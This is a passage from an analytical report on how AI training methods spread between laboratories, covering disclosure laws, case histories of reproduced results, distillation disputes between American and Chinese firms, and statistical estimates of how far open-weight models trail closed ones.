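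The scores also depend on how much effort companies put into reporting. Companies that prepared their own reports did considerably better than the six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, for which the researchers had to gather the information themselves. A company that publishes a lot but doesn't answer the researchers could therefore lose points. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

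The index is a poor guide to what rivals can learn, as DeepSeek's score shows. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release model weights, but they averaged only 30. The averages that Wan and colleagues give imply that the other four companies in the middle group, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, averaged about 40. A rival could learn much more about training a model from DeepSeek's reports than from Anthropic's or OpenAI's, but the index also gives points for things like usage rules.

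The index is meant to inform the public as well as other developers. A regulator, for example, may care more about how a company handles users' data than about how it rewards a model for correct answers. Someone who wants to know whether openness speeds up competitors would have to look at the questions on data, computing and methods separately from the rest.

### What the law requires

Two recent laws require some disclosure regardless of a laboratory's legal form. Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they used for training. They must also document the model's design and training, but they give these documents to regulators on request, not to the public. Businesses that build products on the model receive separate information about what it can and can't do. The Act also protects trade secrets.

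The Act exempts many open-weight models from the documentation duties, which gives developers a small reason to release weights. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, and these are likely to include the most capable ones.

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, focuses on catastrophic risks. The largest developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce these risks. When they release a new leading model, they must describe its intended uses and restrictions and summarise their risk assessments. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, but they may remove trade secrets from the documents they publish.

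Neither law requires a laboratory to explain a new training method to its competitors. The European summary of training data comes closest, but it is too general for a rival to rebuild the dataset. Scores on the index hint at the same limit. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for the Act scored slightly higher than the others, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. Companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign, so the code may have changed little.

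### The value of what is missing

None of these counts measures the value of what laboratories withhold. Suppose a laboratory makes 100 discoveries, of which 99 each cut the cost of training by 0.1% and one halves it. If it publishes only the 99 small ones, it has published 99% of its discoveries, but a rival that uses them all cuts its costs by only about 9%. The laboratory, using all 100, cuts its costs by about 55%.

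If a laboratory instead withheld the 99 small discoveries and published the large one, a count of papers would make it look almost completely closed, even though a rival could use the published discovery to halve its own costs. A yearly count can also fail to distinguish a paper delayed by a six-month embargo from one published immediately.

Weighting papers by citations doesn't correct for research that a laboratory never released, since nobody can cite it. Outsiders also can't work out what share of its discoveries a laboratory published, because they don't know how many it made.

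## Case histories: how long rivals took to reproduce a result

For some of the most famous AI results, we can trace what the laboratory disclosed, which rivals matched the result, how long that took and how the knowledge reached them.

### The Transformer and GPT-3

Google's researchers described the Transformer in June 2017. They gave the design, settings and hardware, and Google released code. Their largest model trained for three and a half days on eight chips, so many university groups could afford to repeat the work. In April 2018 Alexander Rush of Harvard published a line-by-line reimplementation. In June 2018 OpenAI announced its first GPT model, which used the design to predict text rather than translate it. OpenAI clearly didn't need a year to copy the Transformer, and presumably spent most of that time finding a new use for it.

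GPT-3 was much more expensive to copy. OpenAI described its method in May 2020 but withheld the weights and the training code. For Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier studied GPT-3 and eight similar models, mostly in 2022, and consulted about 30 experts.

DeepMind had built a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Meta took 23 months to produce OPT-175B, a deliberate copy that was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on the 14 tests that both developers reported. Few developers tried to copy GPT-3 exactly, probably because a new or better model earns more attention. The only other explicit attempt that Cottier knew of was EleutherAI's, which stopped at 20 billion parameters because the group couldn't get enough chips.

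He thinks the main obstacle was getting enough computing power, followed by getting engineers who knew how to train such large models. He estimates that OpenAI spent $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including experiments and failed attempts, and that Meta spent $6 million on OPT-175B. Meta had better chips and could use methods and free software that others had published in the meantime.

Google and DeepMind already had the chips, the engineers and the data. According to Cottier, they had not realized how useful a model like GPT-3 would be or how predictably language models improved with size. One of Gopher's developers told him that GPT-3 had given DeepMind an "organizational push" to build larger models.

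The finer details in OpenAI's paper seem to have been less useful. Cottier estimates that knowing all the hyperparameters saves 8% of the computing needed to replicate a model like GPT-3, with a plausible range of 1% to 20%. He thinks that if OpenAI had also published its training code, EleutherAI would have finished its 20-billion-parameter model two months sooner, but Meta would have saved only two weeks. These are guesses with wide margins, but they suggest that details help an inexperienced team more than an experienced one, which can work them out for itself.

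Every developer he studied published its training process, design and hyperparameters, although most withheld their code and data. He argues that developers published these details because doing so made their results believable and helped attract researchers.

Some developers also gained time by delaying publication. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier than it did, and DeepMind its Gopher paper nine months earlier. He thinks both delays slowed other developers significantly. He guesses that if OpenAI had never published GPT-3 or the scaling measurements behind it, six months would have passed before anyone else made an equivalent discovery, with a range of one to 18 months.

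### How Cottier's forecasts turned out

In late 2022 Cottier gave a 70% chance that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would publish less about their language models than they had over the previous three years. Within about four months, Google had told its researchers to hold back on publishing and OpenAI had released GPT-4 without explaining its method. He also gave a 65% chance that Google would release fewer of its best language models, and Google has not released the weights of its leading Gemini models. Neither forecast was especially bold, since Google had already withheld its two most recent large language models.

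Cottier expected secrecy among the leading developers to provoke openness among those behind them for at least five years. He gave a 70% chance that some developer would stay within a year of the leaders and deliberately share what it built. That has held so far, with DeepSeek replacing Cottier's main example, Meta, which has moved towards closed models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Baidu, a Chinese company that had been committed to closed models, released a model openly after R1 and cited DeepSeek as a reason. Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps the best ones closed.

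He excluded leaks and espionage because they hadn't yet mattered for language models, but LLaMA's weights leaked a few months later. He also didn't study distillation, which has since become the most disputed channel.

### AlphaFold 2

DeepMind revealed AlphaFold 2's results in November 2020, at a contest in which teams predict the shapes of proteins. It only outlined the method at the time and didn't publish a full description until July 2021. By then a small team at the University of Washington had built its own system, RoseTTAFold.

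According to Epoch AI, the RoseTTAFold team knew that AlphaFold 2 compared related protein sequences and predicted a three-dimensional structure from them within a single network, and roughly which kinds of components that network contained. The team didn't know the network's exact design or how DeepMind had trained it. Within seven months of the contest, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, against about 90% for AlphaFold 2.

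The missing details probably explain part of that gap, but RoseTTAFold also used only about half as much computing. The Washington group had come second in the same contest, so it could use a hint that would have meant little to most people. In 2022, with DeepMind's full paper and code available, another group, OpenFold, trained a system from scratch that matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

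When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it kept the details of the training method secret but disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and is rewarded for the successful ones. It also published graphs showing that o1 improved with more of this training and with more time to think about each question. The graphs showed other laboratories that the approach worked, which would have been the most expensive thing to find out for themselves.

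DeepSeek demonstrated a similar model about ten weeks after OpenAI released o1, and released the finished version, R1, in January 2025, four months after o1. Google released a reasoning model in December. Epoch AI reports that some rivals used several times less computing power than OpenAI. It estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much as o1, although its figure for o1 is speculative. It also repeats an unconfirmed rumour that Anthropic had reimplemented the idea within about two weeks. Anthropic released its first public reasoning model in February 2025, so if the rumour is true, measuring by release dates would put its delay at five months instead of two weeks.

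DeepSeek, unlike OpenAI, explained its method. Within days, students at Berkeley reported reproducing the basic effect in a small model that solved number puzzles, for about $30. Getting the same results at full scale was harder. A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied DeepSeek's published method to the same Qwen model DeepSeek had used in one experiment. Its first attempt scored 30 points on a mathematics competition, while DeepSeek had reported 47. The team suspected that DeepSeek had left out something important. It reached 50 in March 2025, two months after DeepSeek's paper, by changing several details of the training.

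### Learning from human feedback

OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for learning from human feedback in June 2017, in a paper by six researchers who were mostly interested in safety. It's hard to write a rule that rewards a simulated robot for doing a backflip, so they showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which looked more like a backflip. They trained a separate model to predict these choices and used its predictions as the robot's reward. The robot learned the backflip from about 900 comparisons.

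OpenAI began applying reinforcement learning from human feedback to language models in 2019. In March 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. ChatGPT, released eight months later, used nearly the same method. Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude opened to the public in March 2023, about four months after ChatGPT.

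By then the basic method had been public for more than five years, so publication alone hadn't set off a race. Rivals hurried once ChatGPT showed how many people wanted such a product. They also had a head start, since DeepMind and Anthropic had both published their own work in 2022 on training chatbots with human feedback, and Anthropic had an unreleased version of Claude before ChatGPT appeared.

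Some people who worry about advanced AI think the research on human feedback did more harm than good, because it turned an erratic text generator into something companies could sell and drew billions of dollars into the field. Paul Christiano, the 2017 paper's lead author, defended the research in an essay in January 2023. He argued that developers could have made a similar chatbot by training a model to imitate good conversations, that someone would soon have tried human feedback anyway, and that researchers needed to get a simple method working before they could work on harder safety problems. Critics replied that even a modest acceleration was harmful if the world needed more time to prepare.

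OpenAI's 2022 results partly support both sides. Imitating good answers produced much of the improvement over GPT-3, as Christiano's argument requires, but people still preferred the models that had also learned from feedback. Nobody knows whether a chatbot trained without feedback would have become as popular.

The dispute is mostly about whether anyone should have developed the method. Keeping it secret would have had a limited effect, because two leading laboratories had invented it together. Two of the six authors, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, later helped found Anthropic, and a third, Jan Leike, moved from DeepMind to OpenAI and then to Anthropic. Secrecy would mainly have kept the method from Meta, universities and Chinese companies, and only until somebody else thought of it.

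### What moves with people

Several of the people who founded Anthropic in 2021 had built GPT-3, so the company hardly needed OpenAI's paper to build something similar. A publication policy can't stop knowledge from spreading when researchers leave, though higher pay may slow it.

Staff also move from followers to leaders. Epoch AI notes that researchers leave poorer laboratories and universities for richer ones, and it estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. A leader that can hire its rivals' best people may learn as much from them as its rivals learn from the staff it loses.

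Tacit knowledge is valuable partly because it prevents expensive mistakes. Cottier estimated what it would take to replicate GPT-3 on two budgets. With about $2 million of computing, a developer would need engineers and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. With about $10 million, it could afford failed runs and wasted computing, and would need only about four people with two years' experience between them. By these estimates, an ordinary team could make up for its lack of expertise and good hardware by spending roughly $8 million more.

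Followers also can't skip experiments. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese laboratories MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, which they presumably wouldn't do if they could copy a leader's recipe. Even a laboratory that learned the complete recipe on the day of a release would still have to train its model, which might take three months.

### Distillation

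Distillation lets a rival train its own model on the answers of another laboratory's model, even if that laboratory has published nothing about its method. Laboratories routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models.

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, can start very soon after a release. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a paper from November 2024, two months after o1 appeared. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models further. They warned that developers who rely too much on distillation may stop inventing things and come to depend on stronger laboratories.

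DeepSeek tested distillation by training several Qwen models on about 800,000 examples from R1. On a mathematics competition where R1 scored 79.8%, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, one with 7 billion scored 55.5% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI tentatively concludes from this and similar evidence that distillation can reduce the computing needed for broadly similar abilities severalfold, but probably not tenfold. A developer would still need its own reinforcement learning to get good reasoning across many kinds of task, and it has no obvious way to overtake a model by copying that model's answers.

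Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in breach of the company's terms. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's collection, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

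The three accusations differ greatly in scale. If an exchange contains about 10,000 tokens, as Epoch AI assumes, MiniMax collected around 130 billion tokens and DeepSeek about 1.5 billion. MiniMax's total is more than 30 times the number of tokens DeepSeek used to distil R1 into the Qwen models, while DeepSeek's is less than half that number. Distillation from Claude could therefore have helped MiniMax considerably, but it is a poor explanation for DeepSeek's success. Anthropic can count the questions a rival asked, but that count doesn't measure how much the answers improved the rival's model.

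OpenAI made a similar complaint that month, telling Congress that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reported that DeepSeek had not publicly responded. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest campaign yet. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, as saying that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic was trying to hold China back. In September China's commerce ministry called the American allegations groundless and said that American companies distil models too, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026).

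These replies defend the technique more than they answer the charge that particular companies broke Anthropic's terms. But Anthropic has a stake in the dispute. It cited the episode as a reason to limit exports of advanced chips to China, and those limits would also hold back its competitors.

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside the developers' own advances in engineering, algorithms and data.

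### Kimi K3

Moonshot presented Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on some tests, including programming, but not the newer Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, then said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. Moonshot had not responded when NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* appeared.

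Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, analysed K3's answers and found that it identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them. K3's training data therefore probably contained text written by Claude. But Moonshot could have picked up some of that text from public web pages, and K3's calling itself Claude doesn't show which version of Claude it learned from. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that other researchers objected that nobody had produced evidence for the distillation claim, and that some pointed to K3's own technical innovations.

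The dates make it unlikely that most of K3's ability came from Fable. Anthropic published its safety report on Fable 5 on 9 June, five weeks before Moonshot presented K3. That is long enough to improve a nearly finished model with Fable's answers, but hardly long enough to build one of that size from scratch. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV claimed, without proof, that Moonshot was already testing K3 internally in April or May, which would fit.

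### Did withholding the method lengthen the delay?

| Result | What the developer disclosed at first | Who followed | Delay | Main channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, June 2017 | Full method and code | OpenAI, with its first GPT | 12 months | Paper |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Method, but no weights or training code | DeepMind, with Gopher | 7 months | Knowledge that scale worked |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | The same | Meta, with OPT-175B | 23 months | Paper and free software |
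| AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | Results and an outline | University of Washington, with a less accurate system | 7 months | Knowledge that it was possible; the team's own experience |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | A product; the method was largely public already | Google and Anthropic | About 4 months | Proof of demand; earlier papers; staff |
| o1, September 2024 | Results and the type of method | DeepSeek, with R1 | 4 months | Knowledge that it was possible |
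| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Detailed method and weights | ByteDance and Tsinghua, in one experiment | 2 months | Paper |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | A product and test results | Moonshot, with K3, slightly behind | 5 weeks, if K3 counts as a reproduction | Disputed: distillation or Moonshot's own work |

Rivals were no slower when the developer withheld its method. Meta took almost two years to copy GPT-3, even with a detailed paper to work from. DeepSeek had no such paper for o1 and matched it in four months. Secrecy can't have made DeepSeek faster, but GPT-3 was unusually expensive for its time, and by 2024 many more laboratories had the money, chips and staff to respond quickly.

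Comparisons within one case are more informative. Academics got most of the way to AlphaFold 2's performance without its full method, and others matched it once they had the paper and code. After o1, well-funded laboratories took a few months to work out how to train a reasoning model, but students could start training their own within days of DeepSeek explaining its method. Withholding a method therefore seems to keep out weaker teams for longer than it delays strong ones. Missing details may delay a strong team by only weeks or a few months if it already knows the result is possible. That delay would have been a small part of the 23 months Meta took, but it is a large part of a four-month lead.

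If so, a laboratory best protects its lead time by hiding the result as well as the method, as DeepMind did when it kept Gopher secret for a year. A company that sells its best models can't hide its results for long, because customers can see what the models do.

The delays are uncertain because they depend on which dates one compares. Anyone relying on announcements would have thought DeepMind took 19 months to match GPT-3, because it did not announce Gopher until December 2021. Cottier thinks OpenAI could have published GPT-3 four months earlier than it did. If so, its lead was longer than seven months.

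Some labs that seemed to reproduce a rival's result may have been working towards it independently. DeepMind seems to have been working on predecessors of Gopher before it heard about GPT-3. Moonshot described a reasoning model trained in much the same way as R1 in the same week that DeepSeek released R1, so neither lab can have learned the method from the other's paper.

All of these results were also famous, which makes reproduction look faster than it usually is. Laboratories across the industry wanted to match o1, and any that tried and gave up had no reason to announce it. EleutherAI's failure to reach GPT-3's size is known mainly because the group worked in public.

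Most importantly, outsiders can't trace a method they have never heard of. If a laboratory finds a way to train models 20% more cheaply and keeps it secret, rivals have no striking result to imitate, and the method might stay exclusive for much longer than o1's did.

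## Statistical estimates of shared and secret progress

Outsiders may be able to measure the effect of a method that a laboratory keeps secret. If two laboratories use the same amount of computing and one gets a better model, something other than computing must explain the difference. Researchers have used this idea to estimate how much progress comes from computing, from improvements that developers share, and from advantages that one developer has over others. Some also measure how many months open-weight models take to match the best closed ones.

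### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in subjects such as law and physics, and adjusted it so that guessing earned nothing. They worked out the training compute from the number of parameters and tokens, with the rule of thumb described earlier. They then fitted this equation:

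log-odds of a correct answer = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder.

The odds are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The terms after the constant have these meanings:

- The compute term is what a model gains from more computing if its developer and release period stay the same.
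- The period effect is how much better later models did than models with the same compute from the first period, October 2022 to September 2023. The second period ended in June 2024 and the third in March 2025. Mertens and colleagues call this effect shared progress.
- The developer effect is how much better a company's models did than those of small developers with the same compute in the same period. Ten companies, including OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, have their own effects. This is the "secret sauce" of the title.
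- The remainder is whatever is particular to one model, such as extra training for a special purpose.

Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. Shared progress adds 0.69 for the last period, the same as 7.5 times as much compute would, since 0.79 × log₁₀(7.5) ≈ 0.69. Adding 0.69 to the log-odds doubles the odds, so a model that would have scored 50% (odds of 1 to 1) scores about 67% (2 to 1). A model that would have scored 90% (9 to 1) gains much less, rising to 95% (18 to 1).

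The developer effects are larger. Microsoft and Nvidia used compute about 60 times as efficiently as a small developer would, while DeepSeek used it only 2.3 times as efficiently. Models from the same company also differed greatly, so a company's secret techniques don't seem to help all its models equally. After adjusting for developer and period, the ten companies' models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

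### Progress at the frontier and below it

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the performance of the best models to compute (the exact figures are 77% for the best model of the first period and 88% for the best of the last). These shares depend on what level of compute is set as zero, so changes between models are easier to interpret. The table breaks down two such changes, in log-odds. The first is the rise in the best score, from 30.2% for Meta's Llama 2 to 84.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The second concerns the smallest model from a major developer that could score at least 15%.

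| Source of the change | Best model: Llama 2 to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model scoring 15%: Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2, and that increase alone would have raised the score by more than the actual difference between the two models. If this is right, a laboratory that publishes its methods does little to help rivals reach the frontier unless they can also pay for the compute.

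But the comparison exaggerates how much compute grew. OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, four months before Llama 2. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations. Starting from GPT-4 would make the growth about 190-fold instead of 5,000-fold, and compute's contribution 1.8 instead of 2.9.

OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's compute either. Mertens and colleagues took compute estimates for 16 models from the website LifeArchitect.ai and acknowledge that these estimates are very uncertain. The figure for GPT-4.5 is about eight times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released later the same year. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of the assumed compute, and the rest of the regression stayed the same, compute's contribution would fall to 2.1. The model would also look much less inefficient, with an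 individual effect of −0.5.

Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without those 16 models. DeepSeek-V3 then had the best score, and compute still contributed the most, at 1.5 compared with 0.7 for shared progress. However, the contributions they list add up to 1.2, while they report a total of 2.5, so the exact split is doubtful.

Methods matter more below the frontier. The compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold among major developers, and about 8,000-fold when Mertens and colleagues included small developers. Shared progress and developer effects contributed about equally to the 50-fold reduction. Like the earlier case histories, this suggests that better methods mostly help developers match old results with less compute.

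Part of that saving may come from compute that the figures leave out. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training the smaller version on the larger one's outputs. The compute figure for Minitron is about the amount needed for that training alone, so it seems to exclude the compute used to train the larger model. A company without a larger model to start from would save much less.

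### Shared doesn't mean published

The period effect doesn't depend on how an improvement spread. Later models do better for their compute whether OpenAI publishes a method and everyone adopts it, a departing employee takes it to a rival, or several laboratories discover it separately. To estimate the effect of publication, one would need to know which methods went into each model and where its developer learned them, but laboratories that keep their methods secret don't disclose this.

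The developer effects also do not measure secrecy. Nvidia and Microsoft have the largest effects, but Nvidia published the technique behind Minitron, and Microsoft has described how it trained its small Phi models partly on text written by larger models. A published method can look like a company's private advantage if few others use it, or if they lack the data that make it work. The same term would also include the effects of better engineers, carefully chosen data, distillation, and training on questions that resemble the test, which raises a model's score without making it much better at anything else.

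The estimates are also weakest for the laboratories that withhold most. In the regression, OpenAI is estimated to be about ten times as efficient as small developers, but the effect isn't statistically significant. Given the standard error, OpenAI could be anywhere from a fifth as efficient as a small developer to more than 500 times as efficient. The effects for Anthropic and xAI aren't significant either. Most of the 809 models had open weights, so the study provides good evidence that developers differ in efficiency but very little evidence of how much the leaders' secrets contribute to it.

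The figure of 7.5 for shared progress is not very stable either. The coefficients imply about 2.2 for the ten major developers alone, which is statistically indistinguishable from no progress, and about 51 for the half of those developers' models with the most compute. The 809 models are also less independent than they seem, because 770 models on the leaderboard that supplied most of the data trace back to only 211 base models.

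Almost all the shared progress in the main estimate came between the first and second periods, as the effect was 0.70 in the second and 0.69 in the third. The slowdown could mean that secrecy had begun to limit shared progress, since Google and OpenAI stopped explaining their best models in early 2023. But it could also be due to chance or to which models the study included. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they use a lot of extra computing when they answer. This excluded what may have been the most important shared improvement of the last period. When the models were put back, progress at the frontier depended somewhat less on scale.

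On a mathematics test, shared progress was equivalent to an 11-fold increase in compute instead of a 7.5-fold one, and the spread among models from the same developer was 186-fold instead of 41-fold. The value of a method therefore depends on the task.

Publication can influence how much compute developers use. OpenAI's 2020 paper measuring how models improve with scale gave other developers a reason to spend more on computing. The regression would attribute the resulting gains to compute, even if those developers would not have spent the money without reading the paper.

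### How far open-weight models trail

Another approach is to measure how long ago the best closed model was as good as today's best open one. Epoch AI did this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. It estimated that open-weight models trailed by an average of 3.5 months between January 2023 and October 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied a lot. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but in 2024 Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini.

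Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model and found the last date on which no closed model had been clearly better. Its rule was generous, counting an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of simulated re-estimates of the scores. Requiring a higher score instead would have given a lag of six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it appeared in April 2026, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. K2.6 is therefore at least five months behind under the stricter rule, but the generous rule might count it as level with Gemini 3 Pro and give a shorter lag.

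The increase from three months to four is too small to mean much. Four months is well within the uncertainty of the earlier estimate, and Epoch AI calculated the two averages differently.

Other comparisons mostly give longer lags. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best open model in mid-2026 trailed by four to seven months on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months for earlier models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated a gap of six to seven months for a newer model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

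The most recent estimate is shorter. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. But Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 47 on another combined index, against 65 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. A model can be three months behind and still score far below the leader if the leading models have just improved quickly.

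An advantage of measuring the gap in months is that changing the units of the score can't alter which model reached a given level first. The size of a gap in scores does depend on the units. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove that if a score has a maximum, the gap between a developer whose compute grows quickly and one whose compute grows slowly must eventually shrink to nothing. If the score has no maximum, as with the length of the tasks a model can complete, the gap can last or widen. If a leader answers 99.9% of questions correctly and a follower 99%, they are less than one percentage point apart, but the follower makes ten times as many mistakes. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the mistakes takes about 90 times the compute, so the follower would need roughly three million times as much to catch up by scale alone. A lag in months does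 not, however, measure how much the delay matters.

The tests may also differ from the work people want done. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, although it did well on tests in January 2025. They think GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two open models from 2026, can do many of the programming tasks that brought Anthropic most of its growth. Judged by their usefulness for such work, open models may have caught up considerably while the lag Epoch AI estimates hardly changed.

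Epoch AI thinks its estimate may be too low for two reasons. Open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to public tests. The leading laboratories also keep some of their best models unreleased, and these don't count towards the frontier because nobody can test them.

### Why the lag isn't a measure of secrecy

In August 2025 OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models and GPT-5 within two days of each other. The larger gpt-oss model scored 140.8 on Epoch AI's index and GPT-5 scored 150, a wider gap than the average between open and closed models. Secrecy between laboratories can't explain this gap, because OpenAI knew all of its own methods. OpenAI chose to release a smaller and weaker open model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it with less than a tenth of the compute used for GPT-5.

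A developer can also finish a model and publish the weights later. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article on work by the research firm RedMonk, reports that these delays have grown longer and that the reasons for them have shifted from safety reviews to business. Meta released Llama 2's weights on the day it announced the model, but took 96 days to release those of Llama 3.1. That delay is as long as Epoch AI's average lag for 2023 to 2025, but it has nothing to do with how fast Meta learned from its rivals.

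The lag also depends on which companies release their models' weights. It could suddenly shrink if Alibaba released the weights of its best models, even if no one learned anything about how to train a model, and it could suddenly grow if Moonshot stopped releasing weights.

The lag also cannot show whether the retreat from publishing in 2023 slowed rivals down. Epoch AI's series begins in January 2023, only one month before Google told its researchers to hold back their work, so there is almost no earlier period for comparison. The lag is a poor estimate of the diffusion rate in Gan's model as well, because estimating that rate requires separating the follower's own progress from what it learned from others.

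### Can copying make up for ten times less computing?

In April 2026 Epoch AI argued that a laboratory with far less compute than the leaders probably can't catch up with them. Anthropic had spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese laboratories MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A follower can try to invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or train on the outputs of their models, but any of these narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. A method that cuts the cost of everyone's training to a third leaves a tenfold difference in compute unchanged.

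Epoch AI doubts that poorer laboratories will invent faster, because testing ideas takes a lot of computing and some methods, including the Transformer, bring larger gains at larger scale. Richer companies also developed most of the important methods of the past decade, including the scaling measurements and reasoning models. Poorer laboratories do have more reason to look for savings, and they lose less money when a risky training run fails.

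Leading laboratories can also copy from followers. OpenAI and Google can read DeepSeek's papers as easily as MiniMax can and keep their own improvements secret, so open publication by a follower may help the leader stay ahead. Epoch AI also cites an economic estimate that when other firms working on similar technology increase their research by 10%, a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3%. Epoch AI acknowledges that market value isn't the same as model quality, but a benefit of that size gives little reason to think that copying could replace 90% of a laboratory's computing.

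The regression results are similar. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to lift a score from 50% to 69%. All the shared progress measured over about two years adds 0.69. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would therefore still have been slightly behind, even if it had received all of that progress and the leader none.

However, some developers in the regression were much more than ten times as efficient as others, although mostly with small models. Epoch AI accepts that a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could outweigh a tenfold difference, and that distillation can save more compute on a narrow skill such as mathematics than on broad ability. The tenfold figure also covers everything a company spends on computing. A leader with many more customers may use much of that to serve them, which would make the gap in training and experiments smaller.

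The short lags suggest that followers make up a good part of the difference. If each side's effective compute (its computing multiplied by the efficiency of its methods) grows tenfold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's would be a year behind. A follower only four months behind must have nearly half the leader's effective compute, so it has made up a factor of more than four. If effective compute grew only threefold a year, the factor would be about seven. These growth rates are invented, and the calculation doesn't show how much of the catching up comes from copying, distillation, the follower's own ideas or tuning to the tests.

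Two changes in late 2026 may test how much the lag of Chinese models depends on factors other than published research. The American government tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and Zhipu AI reportedly delayed releases because it had fewer chips. In October Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation, the training of other models on Claude's answers. Neither change affects what the leading laboratories publish. Tom's Hardware reports that the lag, now three to six months, could grow to as much as nine. If it does, it will be hard to separate the effect of losing chips from that of losing Claude's answers.

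## What researchers, staff and outside evaluators report

Statistics can't include the methods and models that a laboratory never mentions, but its staff know about some of them. Current staff can tell interviewers what they expect the laboratory to release, and former staff sometimes explain what they couldn't publish.

### Keeping the best models inside

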